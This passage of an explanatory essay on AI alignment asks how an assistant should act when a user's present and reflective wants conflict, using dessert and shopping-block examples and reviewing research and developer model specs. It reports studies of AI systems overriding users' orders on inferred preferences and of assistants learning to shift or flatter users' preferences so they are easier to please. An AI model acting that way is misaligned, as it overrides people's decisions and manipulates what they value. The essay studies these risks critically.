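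In another post, *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, Armstrong considers someone with two sources of reward, one that fades slowly with delay and one that fades fast. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a dessert gives Nora 10 units of pleasure, which lose half their value with each day of delay, and costs her 2 units of health, which lose 1% a day. A dessert *k* days away is then worth

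10 × 0.5ᵏ − 2 × 0.99ᵏ

This comes to 8 today, 3.0 tomorrow, 0.5 the day after and −0.7 in three days. She therefore plans to refuse every dessert at least three days away, but eats every dessert in front of her. Armstrong describes three ways to make her consistent.

Freezing permanently keeps today's weights, under which future pleasure soon counts for almost nothing, so Nora would eat dessert today, tomorrow and the day after, then never again. Balancing makes both rewards lose value at the same rate. If that rate is 1% a day, a dessert next month is worth nearly 6, so she would start planning her weeks around dessert, which she has never done. The remaining approach is based on the life the weights produce rather than the weights themselves. If Nora now has dessert about once a week, the AI looks for a consistent reward function that gives her roughly the same life with less waste and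 inner conflict.

How much dessert that life should contain depends on how Nora sees herself. She may regard her sweet tooth as a sin to eliminate, a quirk to keep, or an indulgence to cut back a little. This approach has the merit of starting from how people describe their own lives, but those descriptions change from day to day. One commenter objected that freezing her current values must be right by definition, since anyone who could redesign herself would choose to keep pursuing what she values now. But Nora would freeze different weights at breakfast than at the table, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

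### Looking behind preferences

All the standards so far start from preferences and then select, correct or extrapolate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is the wrong place to start, because people construct preferences from more basic reasons and values. A preference is only a ranking of one thing above another. If the AI doesn't know why Nora prefers fruit, it can't tell whether she would also want a sugar-free cake, a walk after dinner or a reminder about her blood test.

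They model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates each option by separate values, such as health, friendship and pleasure, then weighs these values against each other where she can, and then decides. The second step sometimes fails. Someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a rich country without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small pay rise in the second country would make it the better option, but for many people it wouldn't. A single reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

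Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial answer, because these account for changes that come from learning, but people also change what they value by choice or through gradual drift. If Nora took up baking and came to love it as a craft, she would care more about cake without being better informed. An AI would then need another basis for choosing between her earlier and later preferences. The researchers propose aligning the AI with society's idea of a good assistant, who respects a person's values and admits when a choice has no best answer. They think society should set this standard collectively, so part of the question would no longer be Nora's to decide alone.

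The criticism seems to apply to much of the field. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in. They collected the papers by following citations to four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback, so the sample probably overstates how common this practice is.

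In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop the alternative as "thick models of value". A thick model has a built-in structure for what can count as a value, so a system can distinguish enduring values from cravings, fads and social pressure. They argue that earlier attempts to repair preferences rely on such judgements without admitting it. Harsanyi has to decide what counts as full information, and Bernheim and Rangel have to decide which conditions are ancillary, but the preferences themselves can't settle either question.

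One thick model treats a value as something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice and cares about for its own sake. If a user says she wants to live healthily, an assistant built on this model would ask what she means by health. She may care more about energy and the joy of moving than about her test results. In one study, a language model interviewed Americans about difficult cases, including how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants who began with a slogan or a Bible verse ended by describing what they would attend to, such as whether the girl could talk to someone with more life experience. Most participants (89%) considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value didn't win.

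People may agree that a process was fair even if it didn't uncover what they value. When an interviewer asks for something deeper than a slogan, people usually offer it, but they may come up with the answer on the spot. Edelman and colleagues list the difference between real moral help and subtle manipulation as an open question, and they describe their approach as still mostly theoretical. The approach also relies on a normative assumption, that tastes and cravings are not values. They defend this as a limit on the form of values and not their content, but someone who considers good food central to their life might disagree.

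### One slice of cake

Nora's choice at the wedding is a harder case than if she had found leftover cake in her kitchen at midnight, craved it and wished she didn't. The table applies the main standards to both situations.

| Standard | Leftover cake, alone at midnight | Slice from the bride |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run self | Refuse | Refuse, because that was the plan |
| Second-order desires | Refuse, because she disowns the craving | Eat, if she wants her affection for her friend to move her |
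| Informed preference | Refuse, if such nights are common enough to affect her health | Eat, unless one slice usually leads to a week of desserts |
| Choices that never conflict | Unranked | Unranked |
| Purified preference | Refuse, if the craving counts as a failure of self-control | Unclear, because either the plan or the choice could be the mistake |
| Meta-preferences | Refuse | Eat, if she thinks friendship should override her rules |
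| Two rewards and a life story | Refuse if dessert is a sin; otherwise it depends how often she has it | Refuse if dessert is a sin, eat if it is an indulgence for special occasions |
| Thick values | Refuse, because a craving is not a value | Eat, if sharing the cake is part of what she values |

Extrapolated volition is missing because Yudkowsky designed it for humanity's future rather than for one person's choice of dessert. A version for one person would probably follow Nora's informed preference, adjusted for the kind of person she wishes to be.

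Most of the standards lead to the same answer at midnight. Even more of them would agree if Nora were allergic to nuts and didn't know the cake contained them. Anyone who allows for missing information would keep the cake away from her, including Bernheim and Rangel, who would discard her choice as suspect. The exception is the standard based on second-order desires, since she may fully approve of her wish to share the cake. Frankfurt's account is about which desires are a person's own, so it has to be combined with another standard when those desires rest on a false belief.

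The standards lead to different conclusions about the bride's slice because Nora has more than one motive for eating it. Under the long-run standard, her plan takes priority even though she made it without thinking about her friend. The rule about conflicting choices doesn't settle the matter, whatever her reasons. Most of the other standards depend on why she wanted the slice, what she usually does after a lapse, and what she hoped to gain from the diet. Nora could tell her assistant most of this in a minute. If she wanted to stay healthy for the people she loves, and one slice rarely leads to another, several otherwise very different standards would favour eating the cake. If she had promised herself that this would be the one evening when she didn't give in, her answer might favour declining it.

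## What an AI should do when present and reflective wants conflict

Nora's assistant could ask her what the cake meant to her, but assistants often have to act on much less information. Suppose Ruth has been spending too much online late at night. On Sunday afternoon she asks her assistant to block a shopping site, and at 1 a.m. on Tuesday she asks it to lift the block without giving a reason. She may be giving in to a short-term desire, or she may have decided on Monday that the block was silly.

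The assistant has at least five options.

| Response | What the assistant does at 1 a.m. | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest request | Lifts the block | The block fails just when Ruth wanted it to work |
| Hold to the earlier request | Refuses | Ruth has no way to change her mind |
| Remind, then obey | Shows her what she wrote on Sunday, then lifts the block if she still asks | She may remember Sunday perfectly well and not care |
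| Impose an agreed delay | Lifts the block in the morning if she still asks | She may need something tonight |
| Act on an inferred preference | Estimates what she really wants from her past behaviour, and does that | The estimate may be wrong, and she never asked for one |

If the assistant always obeys the latest request, the block stops Ruth only when she doesn't want to shop. A reminder helps if she has forgotten why she wanted the block, or is tapping at her phone without thinking. It does less for someone like the smoker, who knows all the reasons not to smoke and smokes anyway.

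The day-ahead limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues reduced people's social media use, which is some evidence for the delay. Such a delay is a mild commitment device, but only if Ruth accepted it on Sunday. If the assistant first introduces it at 1 a.m., it is just refusing her request until the morning.

### Working the decision

Let r be the probability that Ruth has had a considered change of mind. Suppose that wrongly refusing costs her 2, mostly in annoyance, and that wrongly complying costs her 5, because she spends money she meant to save. The right response costs nothing. Then

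expected loss from complying = 5(1 − r)

expected loss from refusing = 2r

Complying is better when 5(1 − r) is less than 2r, so r must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. The threshold is above 50% because wrongly complying does more damage than wrongly refusing.

Now suppose that waiting until morning carries a penalty of 0.5 in every case and reveals whether Ruth has reconsidered or was only tempted, because she will repeat the request only if she has reconsidered. Waiting beats refusing when 2r > 0.5, which means r > 0.25, and beats complying when 5(1 − r) > 0.5, which means r < 0.9.

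| Chance of a considered change of mind (r) | Loss from complying | Loss from refusing | Loss from waiting | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 80% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 95% | 0.25 | 1.9 | 0.5 | Comply |

Estimating r is harder than using it. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 30% of all requests to lift a block come from people who have reconsidered. These people make 5% of their requests between midnight and 2 a.m., while people who are giving in make 25% of theirs then. The odds that Ruth has reconsidered are (0.3 × 0.05)/(0.7 × 0.25), or about 0.09 to 1, so r is about 8% and the assistant should refuse. If she adds that her boots have split, and people who have reconsidered are four times as likely to give a practical reason like this, r rises to about 26%, just enough to make waiting better than refusing.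 But Ruth might learn which reasons work and give them even when she is giving in.

The delay may also not fully separate people who have really reconsidered from those who were only tempted. Suppose that a fifth of the people who were only tempted still want to shop in the morning, and that the assistant then obeys them. The expected loss from waiting becomes 0.5 + 0.2 × 5(1 − r), and waiting is the best response only when r is between 0.5 and 0.875. If a sale ends at 2 a.m., refusing outright is better than waiting, because someone who has really reconsidered loses as much from a delay until morning as from a refusal, and someone who was only tempted still loses 0.5 from the delay. A shop can make it look as if there is such a deadline every night by putting a countdown clock on every page.

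Choosing the losses requires a normative judgment. Setting the loss from wrongly complying at 5 assumes that an impulsive purchase harms Ruth. If the loss were 2 for wrongly complying and 5 for wrongly refusing, the assistant should comply whenever r was above 2/7. Ruth may also be torn, as Nora was, between two things she cares about, in which case there may be no true preference for the delay to reveal.

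### Ruth's right to decide

A more basic objection is that the calculation leaves out Ruth's right to run her own life, or at best counts violating it as one more harm to weigh. If the assistant refuses and she would have regretted shopping, she is better off by this calculation, but she can still complain that the decision wasn't the assistant's to make, because the money and the evening are hers.

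One can try to meet the objection by counting every refusal as a harm. Suppose that being overruled is a loss of 3 for Ruth, whether or not she has reconsidered. The expected loss from refusing is then 3 + 2r, and complying is better once r is above 2/7 instead of 5/7. But a large enough loss from wrongly complying will still outweigh the harm of refusing. If that loss were 50, the assistant should refuse unless it was more than 90% sure that she had reconsidered. Someone who believes that adults have a right to make expensive mistakes with their own money will not accept this, however much harm is assigned to refusing.

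The calculation is also odd because it treats Sunday's request only as evidence. Suppose Ruth's neighbour has never asked for a block, but the assistant is 95% sure that he will regret tonight's shopping. By the same arithmetic, it should block the site for him too. Most people would call that paternalism, meaning interfering with someone's choices for his own good without his consent. They would object much less to holding Ruth to her own request, even if she and the neighbour were equally likely to regret shopping.

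The assistant therefore has to treat Sunday's request as permission as well as evidence. It could first work out which responses Ruth has authorised, and use the calculation only to choose among those. If she said on Sunday, "Don't let me back in before morning, whatever I say," she has authorised the delay. If she only said, "Block this site," it is unclear whether she expected the assistant to resist her, and it should do little more than remind her and then obey. The assistant could avoid most of the difficulty by asking on Sunday what it should do if she wants the site back at night, which would let Ruth set the values of 2, 5 and 0.5 herself.

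This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can usually withdraw their consent, and it isn't obvious why the permission she gave on Sunday should still hold when she objects on Tuesday. The best reply is that an overnight delay postpones her decision without taking it away. She can also buy the same coat elsewhere or delete the assistant. A block that she could not lift for a year would need much clearer consent and some way to end it in an emergency.

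### Obedience against inference

The fifth option, acting on an inferred preference, has a formal argument behind it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that infers a person's preferences from her orders and then takes the action those preferences favour. The person knows what she wants, but her orders are noisily rational, so she sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot's autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns by using its own judgement:

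Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

If the robot has the right model of the person and makes the best use of her orders, Δ is never negative. This is because the robot can always obey, so the option that looks best given everything it has learned cannot be worse on average than obeying. Milli and colleagues also prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. As it learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are right. People who make more mistakes can eventually gain more from such a robot, but it takes longer to learn what they want.

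Suppose Ruth wants the site blocked every night but taps the wrong button one night in ten. An obedient assistant unblocks the site on those nights. An assistant that infers her preference will eventually keep it blocked every night.

A wrong model of the person can reverse this. In simulations where people's preferences depended on ten features of each action, a robot whose model included too few of them could do worse than an obedient robot. For example, Ruth may have meant what she said on that one night in ten, because her daughter needed something for school. If the assistant's model of Ruth doesn't include her daughter, it will overrule her on the nights when she is right, while an obedient assistant would make no mistakes. Including irrelevant features in the model did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still learned the right preferences eventually.

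Misjudging how random the person's mistakes are can be harmless too. One of the robots in the paper uses the preferences that make the observed orders most likely. Assuming the wrong noise level scales all its estimates by the same factor, so the same action still looks best. For the theoretically best robot, the wrong noise level can change which action looks best, because this robot also has prior beliefs about the person, and the noise level determines how far her orders can shift them.

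None of this covers temptation, because temptation is not random. Suppose Ruth wants the site blocked but gives in and asks for it on 60% of nights. An obedient assistant fails her on those nights by opening it. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she prefers to shop, and will eventually open the site on the other 40% of nights, against her orders and her wishes. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not really noisily rational and suggest studying other models.

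They also propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether each order, taken by itself, makes sense under its model. If many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This check worked well when the model was missing features. It would probably not detect temptation, because "open the shopping site" makes sense as an order from someone who likes shopping.

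They advise aiming for robots that judge when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience until the models are better. That is sensible for slips and misunderstandings, where a person gives one order and may not have meant it. But Ruth has given two orders, and the assistant can't follow both.

### The duties of a fiduciary

Fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and investment advisers, know more than the people who rely on them, called principals, and have a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) applies these duties to AI systems run by organisations that are fiduciaries. The designer identifies the setting and the principals, assesses the principals' best interests, and then makes the system loyal to those interests and careful in pursuing them.

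If the shop pays the assistant's developer a commission, the developer makes money whenever the assistant lifts a block. A loyal assistant must not let this affect its answer. Benthall and Shekman list duties that other scholars have suggested for AI assistants, including avoiding conflicts of interest, being open about what the system optimises, and asking users for enough input.

But loyalty to Ruth doesn't determine which request to follow, since she made both. An investment adviser has the same difficulty when a client agrees to a long-term plan and then rings in a panic to sell everything. The adviser's duty of loyalty includes executing the client's instructions well, which favours selling, while the duty of care includes investing prudently, which favours the plan.

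In one of the legal theories that Benthall and Shekman describe, no contract can cover every situation, so the duties owed to such a client stand in for the terms both sides would have agreed to if they had been able to negotiate everything. The client would probably have wanted a warning and a short pause, followed by the sale if she still insisted. Ruth would probably have wanted a delay until morning, with an exception for emergencies.

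But a guess about what Ruth would have agreed to is much weaker than her agreement, and a developer could use a convenient guess to excuse almost any refusal. Human fiduciaries must keep records and account for their actions, and courts can review their conduct. An assistant held to the same standard should at least be able to show Ruth on Wednesday why it refused. The European Union's Data Governance Act imposes such duties on some companies that manage people's data, but it is unclear whether the law will require the same of AI systems, and Benthall and Shekman take no position on which systems the law should cover.

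### How an assistant can change what Ruth wants

So far, Ruth's wants have stayed the same while the assistant tried to infer them. In *Humans are not agents*, Stuart Armstrong considers someone who doesn't want to live beyond a hundred but who will want, every year, to survive until the next. He lives forever if the short-term want always takes priority, and dies after a century if the long-term one does. He has no settled view about which should take priority, so asking him doesn't help.

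An AI that manages a man's diary might have to choose which of two philosophers he meets first. One would persuade him to follow his long-term preferences, and the other his short-term ones. He would keep the first view he adopted, no matter whom he met later. The AI is supposed to satisfy his preferences, but by choosing the philosopher it also decides what those preferences will be.

A reminder at 1 a.m. can work in a similar way. "You were saving for a holiday" and "the sale ends in an hour" may both be true, and whichever the assistant shows first could decide Ruth's choice. She is probably less easily led than Armstrong's man, and she can consider both. The assistant could also let her write the reminder herself on Sunday, though this puts her long-term view first.

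Training can make such influence systematic. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget this and order fast food. If developers train the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then ends up truly content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

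Instead of assuming one fixed reward function, Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can change:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a leads from situation s and state of mind θ to situation s′ and state of mind θ′. Each outcome now has one score for each state of mind, and someone has to choose which scores count.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Ruth now values each night with the block at 1 and each night without it at −3. The assistant could spend the first night lifting the block and persuading her that saving is pointless. After that, she would value every night of shopping at 2. The table shows how two policies score over a week.

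| Preferences that count | Keep the block | Persuade her to shop |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has each night | 7 | 9 |
| Those she has at the end of the week | 7 | 14 |
| Those she had on Sunday | 7 | −21 |

An assistant that maximises the total of Ruth's nightly satisfaction should persuade her, even if it has no incentive to sell anything, because she is easier to please if she enjoys shopping. Over fewer than five nights, persuasion would not increase that total. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible states of mind. If the new state allows a higher average reward than the old one, an AI that looks far enough ahead will always do best by bringing about the new state.

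Making the AI short-sighted is only a partial remedy, because some kinds of influence bring immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks now but loses users' trust later, and only a system that looks ahead will take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight ways to choose whose scores to use.

| Objective | Preferences used to judge what happens | How it can go wrong |
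|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those she ends up with | Ignores her earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial | Those she starts with | Locks in old wants after a real change of mind |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still reward influence |
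| Constrained real-time | Her current ones, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May leave the AI with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Her current ones, one step at a time | Makes the AI less capable and still permits quick influence |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Requires designers to know which set is correct |
| Unambiguous improvement | All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the AI at least as good as doing nothing | Often, only doing nothing qualifies |

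They consider recommender systems that learn from engagement closest to the real-time objective, and standard RLHF close to the final one, since people judge an answer after reading it. This gives a model an incentive to flatter or mislead people before they judge. Approaches that correct for biases, such as that of Evans and colleagues, and Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition both use a privileged set of preferences.

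Relying on Sunday's preferences can lead an AI to change people, even though it seems the safest choice for Ruth. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An AI that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there after he has come to hate it. Holding Ruth to Sunday's request indefinitely would be a milder case of the same mistake.

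Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the AI knows all the person's possible preferences and how they change, so better inference won't remove the problem. They are somewhat reassured that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) consider influence unavoidable because people form their preferences partly through the tools they use. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the feed shifted the emotions users expressed. They object that a rule allowing only unambiguous improvements would usually lead an AI to do nothing. They would let the AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change that person.

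One limit concerns conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, which run from immediate wants through goals and commitments to values. If D(t) measures how strongly the layers disagree at time t, the AI must keep

Σ γᵗD(t) ≤ ε

where γ sets how much later conflicts count and ε is the amount of conflict that the designers allow. Another limit restricts how much the person, looking back at the end, would wish that things had gone differently. Kanwal and Tran also want safeguards against manipulation and distorted beliefs.

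The limits on conflict and regret leave a loophole. An assistant could end the conflict between Ruth's urge to shop and her plan to save by talking her out of the plan, and she would later approve of this. The safeguard against manipulation would have to prevent it, so the proposal depends heavily on defining manipulation well. Designers would also have to measure the disagreement between layers and choose ε. Kanwal and Tran describe their formal model as a sketch.

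They do report that choosing an option often makes people value it more, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. Developers should therefore be careful about judging an assistant's decision by asking users afterwards. If the assistant lifts the block and Ruth buys a coat, her satisfaction on Wednesday is poor evidence that lifting the block was right.

### What developers ask of their models

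AI companies have begun to publish their own answers. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Anthropic warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. It wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good.

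Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. By this standard, Ruth can reasonably rely on the assistant to keep her off the site, since she asked for that when she was calm.

Other parts of the document support lifting the block. Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. Taken together, the document's guidance seems closest to reminding Ruth and then obeying her, unless on Sunday she clearly asked for more resistance. Anthropic admits that deciding how much latitude to give users is difficult.

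OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, includes the general principle of maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue independently. The models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI also puts users' benefit ahead of revenue and of time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

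According to *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, a later instruction overrides an earlier one when both have the same authority. On a simple reading, the model should therefore lift the block. But Sunday's request was about how to treat later requests, and if the latest instruction always took priority, Ruth could never give that kind of instruction. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern other matters, such as teenagers and false premises.

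A company that builds a site-blocking app on one of these models could settle the question in advance. Anthropic allows such companies to restrict what users can change, and OpenAI includes developers' instructions in its chain of command. If the app's instructions keep every block in place until 7 a.m., the model has a clear reason to make Ruth wait. If she knew about the delay when she chose the app, she agreed to it.

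These documents set out what the companies intend, and models may behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges this and promises to report the gaps. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported early results on how well the company's models followed the Model Spec, but OpenAI has since replaced those models several times. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment is more recent. The two companies' models differed in how often they put people's instructions ahead of those people's earlier choices, but nobody in the experiment was trying to resist a temptation.

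Researchers could test this more directly by giving a model many versions of Ruth's two requests, varying the hour, the reason she gives and what she agreed to on Sunday. A model that respects both her plans and her right to decide should keep a delay she asked for but not impose one she never accepted. Researchers could also check whether the model's answer changes when the shop is paying.
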